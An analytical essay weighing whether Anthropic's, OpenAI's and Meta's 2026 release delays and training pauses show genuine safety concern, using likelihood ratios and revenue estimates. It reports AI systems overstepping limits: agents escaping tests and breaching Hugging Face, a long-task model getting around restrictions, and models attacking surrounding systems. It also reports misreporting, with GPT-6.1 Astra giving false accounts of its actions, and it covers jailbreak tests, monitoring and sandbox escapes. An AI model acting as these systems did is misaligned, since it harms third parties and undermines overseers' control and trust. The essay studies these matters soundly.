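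However, OpenAI had not made GPT-5.5's full hacking ability generally available. It used classifiers to block high-risk requests, and verified security workers could apply for looser limits. OpenAI also offered a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Increases ‘Trusted Access for Cyber’*. The release of GPT-5.5 therefore showed that a lab could sell a model of this kind with safeguards, but it would not have justified Anthropic selling Mythos Preview without them.

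Anthropic may have been unable to do the same in April because it had started on safeguards later. OpenAI had introduced safeguards specific to cyberattacks with GPT-5.2 in December, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February without safeguards that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. A lab worried about cybercrime would have to wait until its safeguards caught up, but a lab might also wait because it worried only about lawsuits or because its cheaper model would not be ready until June. The 47-day wait is modest evidence of concern. It is stronger evidence than Anthropic's wait after ChatGPT because this time Anthropic had a finished model that outsiders had tested.

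OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.5-Cyber also suggest that Anthropic's restraint was not unusual. According to the LessWrong post that lists the Opus prices, OpenAI and Google would also have acted responsibly if they had developed Mythos. If that is right, the decision to limit Mythos's release doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. It could still be evidence of safety concern, since all three labs may care about cybercrime.

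### Marcus's charge and the new safeguards

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards, and gave existing partners Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

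Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought the quick release showed that the warning was a sales tactic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it back to GPT-2 and Amodei's time at OpenAI. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warning, and said the company had then tacked on some guardrails and released the model.

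Anthropic replies that its guardrails made the June release of Fable 5 possible. When the model's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. AISI made progress toward one in brief testing. Anthropic had said in April that it would release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the June release followed its stated plan. In November, it still limited the version with fewer safeguards to vetted users.

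Marcus is right that the public had no way to hold Anthropic to a standard. In April the company did not specify how well the safeguards had to work, and in June it decided for itself that they were good enough. It also acknowledged wanting to release the model quickly. A lab seeking attention and then sales would have done much the same.

Anthropic's safeguards were broader than a publicity campaign required, and they made the product worse. Fable 5 did not itself answer most questions about biology and chemistry, although Anthropic advertised the same underlying model's skill at drug design. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks, a change that it said had real drawbacks with those customers. Fear of lawsuits could explain both these restrictions and the original decision to hold the model back. The data might also be useful for other purposes,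 although Anthropic promised not to train models on it.

A lab worried about cybercrime would have limited Mythos Preview with a probability of, say, 0.9. A lab without that worry would have faced the same chip shortage, the same prospect of being blamed for a wave of break-ins, and the same chance of free publicity, so it might also have limited the release, perhaps with probability 0.45. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises an observer's confidence that Anthropic was worried from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks that fear of blame alone would have led almost any company to limit the release would use a ratio closer to 1.

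### The suspension in June

Three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew both models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order did not explain the concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

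Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

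Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best model, but the suspension isn't evidence of its motives, because any lab would have had to obey the order, whether or not it cared about safety. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic chose to shut the models off for everyone, but it said this was the only way to be sure of complying, and any lab would have had trouble checking every user's nationality overnight.

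The objection is no better as evidence of indifference, because a lab that cared about cybercrime and trusted its new safeguards would also have objected to an order it believed prevented little harm. Anthropic had an interest in emphasizing the danger in April and in playing it down in June, so AISI's tests are a better guide to the risk than either statement.

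## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release, 2026

Unlike Anthropic, which had no choice about suspending its models in June, OpenAI chose to hold back its own work several times that summer and autumn, but two public failures prompted most of its decisions. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, a research model got onto the internet during training that should have been offline.

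Two of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Some weeks before July 20 | Not published |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From about July 20 | Resumed piece by piece |
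| RL training of its latest models intended for release | Between the July breach and August 18 | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | More than two weeks |
| Work on the Astra model that did not meet new security rules | From August 7 | Much of it still halted on August 18 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until October 1 | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
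| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | September 28 | Release canceled |

### Why a pause after a failure proves little

After a public failure, a lab that cares only about lawsuits, regulators and customers also has good reason to stop. To include this in the lab model, let L be the penalties and lost business the lab expects if it carries on and its models cause another incident. The lab pauses if B + H + L exceeds R, where R is now the value of carrying on without interruption.

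Suppose R is 250 and B is 50. In an ordinary month L might be 10. The concerned lab's total is then 50 + 300 + 10 = 360, which exceeds R, so it pauses. The indifferent lab's total is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80, so it carries on. After the indifferent lab's agents have broken into another company, L might be 300, which raises its total to 370, so it pauses as well.

The pauses that followed the July breach also share a cause, so an observer should count them as little more than one piece of evidence. They were limited in scope, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products and other research continued. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total cost. Experts told Fortune that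 the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The new monitoring is a more lasting expense, an installment cost in Quek's terms. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But the monitoring also protects OpenAI's systems from its own agents, which any company would want.

A statement by Anthropic counts against the idea that every lab would have paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which had disclosed similar escapes, said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI therefore stopped some of its training without assurance that its closest rival would do the same, while both companies were preparing for expected stock market debuts. However, OpenAI's breach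 was more notorious, and Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

After a failure, a lab's restraint is more informative when it goes beyond preventing a repeat. For example, the lab might pause before anyone else knows about the problem, hold back models not involved in the incident, or stay paused after fixing the fault.

### Before and after the investigations

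Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. That was after the August pauses but before the September pause and the cancellation. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters on September 30, two days after the cancellation, but according to Axios, the FTC had begun it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company learned of the FTC inquiry, so fear of the FTC could have influenced every decision from late July onward.

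Only the pause on the long-running model clearly came before the breach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had disproved a conjecture in geometry by working alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. It wrote on July 20 that this limited use had resumed "several weeks" earlier. The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, so the pause must have begun and ended before it.

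Outsiders had already seen the result of one of the model's unauthorized actions, and some had used it, but there is no sign that anyone complained. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted without outside pressure. But it had a commercial reason to act, because an agent that ignores its limits can damage the company's own systems. If a concerned lab would have restricted such a model with probability 0.9 and an indifferent lab with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as for GPT-2.

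Even that figure relies on OpenAI's own account, which doesn't give the date or length of the pause. OpenAI published the account on July 20. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that was also the day OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training. The account described OpenAI catching a problem early, which was useful to the company because it was about to admit it had missed a much larger one.

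OpenAI's earlier caution had also been narrow. In August, the company acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools.

### Astra and the 2023 framework

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had concluded the night before that Astra might be at this level. It halted any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

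Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, so this halt went beyond responding to that breach. It also meets the test of advance commitment better than the limits on GPT-2, the first Claude or Mythos Preview, none of which followed from a published rule. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

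OpenAI still decided for itself whether Astra had met the trigger and when the safeguards were good enough. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the halt. Because it had never announced a release date, outsiders can't tell whether customers got Astra a month late or roughly on time.

By September OpenAI had evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These figures compare two models rather than Astra before and after the halt, so they don't show what the delay achieved.

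Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an outside test by the UK's AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. OpenAI, however, had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best kept to what people intended. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but a company that wants to end a delay has an incentive to choose tests that support doing so.

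The halt does less well on the publicity test, for the same reason as the announcement of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The halt may also have pleased the government, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

OpenAI also used the summer's restraint in its lobbying. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter for people who work on policy, appeared alongside news of the company's call to update SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. One proposed change would require labs to monitor models during training for signs of serious incidents. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring, so the change would impose a similar cost on its competitors. A lab could support this because it believed in monitoring or merely because it disliked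 paying for it alone.

### The September pause

In a post in early September, OpenAI cited the summer pause as proof that it would slow or stop when it found a safety risk unacceptable. After the incident on September 20, it stopped the affected training run and then, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It disclosed this on September 25.

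OpenAI decided to resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and running further simulated attacks on the system. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at September 20, so OpenAI seems to have counted from the day it stopped the first run, and the wider pause may have been a little shorter.

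As it had said it would, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways to escape, which the company then fixed, but outsiders have not confirmed that the fixes were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

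OpenAI announced the pause within five days of starting it, but took 22 days to announce, on October 23, that training had resumed. Until then, anyone relying on its announcements would have thought its most important training was still paused. OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait, because its agents had found a flaw in widely used software and the software's maintainers needed time to respond. Still, a lab that gets credit for a pause should announce the end of it promptly.

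The incident also tested a rule that OpenAI had published a month earlier, in August. Under the rule, staff should pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Mint, the monitors flagged the model's behavior after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI missed the deadline by roughly two hours. The rule was specific enough for outsiders to notice a missed deadline, unlike most promises labs have made about pausing.

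Beyond the repairs, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, IANS reported, even though the training process had correctly penalized the model's behavior. A lab indifferent to safety would have been more tempted to patch the network and continue. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how valuable the model was, and if it was a small experiment, OpenAI gave up little by abandoning it.

### What canceling GPT-6.1 Astra cost

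On September 28, while its training was still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on without asking for permission or gave a false account of its actions. Mint also reported that the model was less prone to "laziness" (giving up on hard tasks) and was not the one behind the September incident.

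The same faults also make the product worse. OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming tool, where people would give it long jobs and check the results later. Few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It is therefore unusually hard to tell whether OpenAI acted out of safety concern or because the product was unfinished. OpenAI published no numerical standard that the model had failed, so outsiders can't check whether an earlier model with similar faults had passed.

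The cost depends on what customers did instead. OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that was a near-substitute, and GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. It also kept the base model from which it had made GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could train that further and recover much of its investment. The revenue forgone is roughly

weekly revenue × increase the model would have brought × share of it not recovered × weeks until a replacement

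Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August and, citing unnamed sources, near $70 billion in late September. The calculation below uses a figure between the two, $52 billion, which is $1 billion a week. Its other inputs are assumptions.

| Case | Increase in revenue | Share not recovered | Weeks | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 6 | $60 million |
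| Middle | 10% | 30% | 13 | $390 million |
| High | 20% | 50% | 26 | $2.6 billion |

Without the substitutes, the middle case would have been $1.3 billion. The table leaves out the cost of serving the model, which would lower the loss, and the revenue lost from customers who left for good, which would raise it.

OpenAI had more at stake than sales. Bloomberg reported on September 29 that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If releasing GPT-6.1 Astra carried a 1% chance of an incident that would cut the valuation by a tenth, the expected loss to OpenAI's owners would be $1.4 billion, more than three times the middle estimate of forgone revenue. After two breaches, and with a Senate inquiry open and investors deciding whether to buy, a lab indifferent to safety could easily have canceled the release to protect its valuation.

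Investors could also have taken the cancellation badly. Companies raising money like to show progress, and OpenAI had to explain the missing model on the eve of its annual developer conference. It could have quietly postponed the launch or blamed a technical problem, since customers did not yet have the model. Instead it said publicly that its newest model was in some ways more deceptive than its predecessor. This unflattering admission does better on the publicity test than the August announcement about Astra.

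The September pause makes the cancellation harder to interpret because it had already put an October launch in doubt. OpenAI could not retrain the model while training was stopped, and as of September 28 it had not said when training would resume. If a concerned lab in this position would have canceled with probability 0.6 and an indifferent one with probability 0.35, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, which raises an observer's confidence in OpenAI's concern from 50% to 63%. An observer who has already counted the September pause as evidence should raise their confidence by less.

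### Meta's delay of a Muse model

ETV Bharat reported in mid-September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had also delayed a model, one in its Muse series, over safety and security concerns. In the same remarks, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. Altman had agreed with Amodei a few days earlier that it should.

Meta had some basis for concern. It had reported that its models, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to escape from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But the delay does poorly on every test. Zuckerberg described it afterward, no published rule required it, and outsiders can't estimate the lost sales without knowing when Meta had planned to launch and whether the model was ready. The claim also served his argument, because governments have less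 reason to require delays if labs already delay dangerous models on their own. He may have been telling the truth, but a chief executive whose model was simply late could have said the same thing.

### What employees told Axios

Lab employees can see much of what outsiders have to guess, including whether a model works and what managers say about it in private. In November, Axios published a report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays Axios's claim that "multiple" employees feared executives would choose profit over safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, insiders were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought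 the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

This is evidence against the executives, but it is hard to weigh. The sources are anonymous, and the accounts don't specify how many made the charge about profit or which company they worked for. Anthropic alone had thousands of employees, so a few alarmed researchers would be easy to find under almost any management, and the most worried have the most reason to talk to a reporter. As relayed, the sources expressed a fear about future decisions and did not say that executives had ordered the summer's pauses for show.

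IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report included no reply from executives to the specific charge about profit. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither statement is a costly signal, because a company can say these things without delaying or withholding a model.

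The employees' alarm gives managers another commercial reason for restraint. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI's researchers were seriously worried after the Hugging Face breach. If a lab carries on as before, researchers that worried may leave for a rival or leak its hidden problems to the press. Even executives who cared only about profit might therefore pause training and cancel a release.

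## Anthropic's delayed training run, late 2026

In October 2026, Dario Amodei and one of Anthropic's critics argued publicly about whether the company's caution was real. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model, which gave them a new case to argue about.

### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

The argument began on October 16, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft federal law on AI safety in Congress. The full text of the leaked bill, 37 pages long, came out three days later. A software developer who uses Claude summarized the terms in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party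 evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in 2025. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would update the language on state law.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin reported. Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer and hurt Anthropic commercially. They included the Mythos delay, turning away companies under Chinese control, its role in SB 53, and biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals cite them when selling against Claude. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

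SB 53 provides evidence for both sides, since Anthropic supported the law and then drafted a bill that might have weakened it. The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it to impress the public. But Anthropic may have asked for less than it wanted. Some politicians had already tried to block state AI laws in 2025, so it might have offered to override state rules to win votes.

### What a list of nine decisions can show

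Amodei picked his examples and Anthropic's critics pick theirs, so neither list is a fair sample of what the company did.

Suppose a lab makes 30 decisions in which safety and profit conflict. A careful lab chooses safety with probability 0.7 each time, and an indifferent lab with probability 0.3. On average, the careful lab chooses safety 21 times and profit 9 times, and the indifferent lab does the reverse. Defenders and critics of either lab can therefore usually each name nine decisions that support their view. The indifferent lab chooses safety at least nine times with a probability of about 57%, and the careful lab almost always does, so nine such decisions favor the careful lab by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8.

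An observer who saw all 30 decisions would learn much more. If 18 favored safety and 12 did not, the ratio would be (0.7/0.3)<sup>6</sup>, or about 160, provided the decisions were independent. Even three decisions drawn at random, two for safety and one against, would give a ratio of 2.3, which is more informative than the list of nine.

Outsiders mostly lack a record of the times Anthropic put other priorities ahead of safety. Some cases are public, such as when it dropped its promise to pause and when it loosened a security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4. Others would appear only in internal documents, for instance if managers cut a test short or released a model over their staff's objections. thezvi points out that circumstances sometimes leave Anthropic no choice. Such decisions should not be counted as choices for or against safety.

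Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", also makes his examples harder to interpret. The idea is that responsible conduct attracts recruits and customers, so other companies copy it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. If this works as he describes, restraint brings in talent and business, which raises B in the lab model, and labs that care little about harm will imitate it. This may well make AI safer, but it also makes restraint weaker evidence that a lab is motivated by safety.

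### From the prospectus to the essay

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on October 26. In the risk section, quoted by Tech Trenches, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next base model by "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.) Anthropic also warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which cites Reuters.

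On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published his essay. He announced three measures:

- Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research could continue.

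Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's condition for a longer delay: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

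The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay, since "at least six weeks" is also "more than a month". Hindustan Times called it a pause in training, but if the run was due in November, Anthropic postponed training that had not yet started. Moving a run from November to January could mean a delay of 32 to 91 days. If the delay was exactly six weeks, the original date was November 20 or later, so the run was at most ten days late when Amodei published his essay, and most of the delay was still only promised.

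In October, the stated purpose of the delay was to stop theft of the weights, and the November document added a second purpose, improving alignment. The October reason fits commercial self-interest better, because any company would want to protect a secret this valuable. But the October document was a risk factor about security, so it might have had no reason to mention alignment.

According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But Anthropic had disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had good commercial reasons to fear another escape, even if none of these had prompted the delay.

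### Investors and the public

The two disclosures had different readers, and Anthropic had different reasons to shade the truth for each.

| | Prospectus, October 26 | Essay, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors | The public, lawmakers and other labs |
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Stated purpose | Protecting weights from theft | Protecting weights and improving alignment |
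| Likely temptation | To make safety look cheap | To make the sacrifice look large |
| Penalty for a false statement | Lawsuits, in which investors generally need not prove intent | Lost reputation, and lawsuits if the company deliberately misled the market |

The prospectus also went through a more demanding review at the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft to the commission on June 1 and amended it five times before publication.

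This makes it very likely that Anthropic did choose to delay the run. It is weaker evidence of why, because it is hard to prove in court that a company's motive differed from the one it gave. The disclosure itself was also a small sacrifice. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic listed about 94 pages of them, so omitting the delay might have been riskier than including it.

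An admission is most credible when it hurts the company with the people reading it. In the prospectus, that admission is the delay itself. thezvi concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so it would not have wanted to invent one. According to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic had also written in a draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. In the essay, the most credible admission is Amodei's acknowledgment in the notes that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time.

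### What Anthropic gave up

Postponing pretraining costs almost nothing at first. The loss comes months later, if the finished model reaches customers late. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose the next generation of models would raise that by 15%. A six-week delay would then cost about $1.2 billion in sales, or about $0.8 billion if research during the delay makes up two of the six weeks. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve customers or train smaller models, which would reduce the loss further.

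Amodei emphasized the company's position in the race more than its sales. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and it would put Anthropic behind a rival it had led by two weeks.

In the short run, however, Anthropic had plenty of new models to sell. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It also had finished models in reserve. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express describes three unreleased models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. One of them may have become a November release.

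The pause in general releases could therefore have been more expensive than the delay in pretraining, because it affected models that Anthropic had already paid to build. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches. But he didn't name the models or give their planned release dates, so outsiders can't estimate the affected sales. Anthropic can also use an unreleased model for its own research once it considers that safe, so the pause may be a case of protecting a lead through secrecy.

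The 14-day rule is a much smaller sacrifice. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only what the newest model adds. If it makes their work 10% faster, two weeks without it delay them by about a day and a half. Anthropic would probably have spent some of those two weeks testing the model anyway. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would be a real burden, but nobody has to bear it unless Congress acts.

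Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Anthropic confirmed its delay twelve days later, so it persisted after a rival's release. This is weak evidence of concern for safety, because giving up that soon would have been surprising under almost any motive. The decision in January will be more informative, especially if Google is ahead by then and Anthropic's security work is unfinished.

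### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay. They were up about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI.

The developer at Tech Trenches inferred that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". This is too strong, because investors had known since October 26 that the delay would last more than a month. On November 30 they learned only about the other two measures and that the delay might be a week or two longer than they had assumed. The price they paid for the shares on November 19 should already have reflected most of the delay.

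Investors also had other reasons to buy that day. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so the many funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The shares' gain grew during the day, which is consistent with the funds' buying but doesn't prove that it caused the rise. Amodei had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which it could now build faster with Claude. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that this passage drew investors' attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Some investors may have read the essay's call for caution as good news about Anthropic's products.

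The effect on Anthropic's valuation still matters for judging its motive. The company was valued at around $1.3 trillion, so a 1% rise would be worth $13 billion, more than ten times the estimated $1.2 billion in lost sales. A lab indifferent to harm would also have delayed the run if it expected the announcement to raise its valuation that much. But managers who expected investors to welcome the delay are unlikely to have first disclosed it among the risks.

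### Who could have checked

Outsiders saw neither the original November date nor any schedule showing the day pretraining begins. The METR researchers who worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 were best placed to check. That period probably includes the company's decision to delay. Anthropic gave them figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing, along with forecasts for future models, according to METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They also interviewed staff.

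METR may therefore have seen the original schedule, but it was there to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On November 5, it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

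At that pace, Anthropic gives up as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve, so the delay was a larger sacrifice than it would have been a year earlier. But the same finding shows that Anthropic's September call for a slowdown had changed little inside the company. METR's figures also give investors evidence that Anthropic is very good at building AI, so Anthropic's decision to let METR publish them two weeks before the listing does poorly on the publicity test.

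According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If she was right, the company had reached a level of danger that it had defined in advance. But version 3.0 of the policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead or all its close rivals are careful, and Amodei described the November measures as voluntary. The delay may therefore have gone further than the policy required, which would make it somewhat better evidence of safety concern than compliance would be.

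Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. It acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. METR accepts no payment for such work, though the labs it evaluates give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

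ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defense of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would help other labs go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but a lab concerned only with commercial sensitivity would have removed much the same passages. Neither reason would justify hiding the planned start date of an Anthropic training run, since a rival could learn little from it.

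METR's investigation was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with these evaluators, but thezvi concluded that the labs were not providing the full "employee-like access" they had promised, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. To confirm the delay, an evaluator would need dated plans for the run and proof that the computers and data would have been ready. To check the 14-day rule, the evaluator would need records of which research projects used the new model, and would have to judge which of those projects counted as safety work. The evaluator would also need permission to publish the result.

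That confirmation would make the delay stronger evidence of safety concern. Suppose a concerned lab would deliberately postpone such a run with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.1 would miss its date for technical reasons and present the delay as caution. For an indifferent lab, suppose the figures are 0.1 (mainly to protect its secrets) and 0.15. An observer who can't tell a deliberate delay from a missed date has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.25, or 2, which raises confidence in the lab's concern from 50% to 67%. If an evaluator confirmed that the lab had been ready to start, the ratio would be 0.4/0.1, or 4, and confidence would rise to 80%. The prospectus is partial evidence that the delay was deliberate, because presenting a missed date as a choice would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. A ratio of about 3 is therefore reasonable for someone who accepts these probabilities.

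### The case against Anthropic

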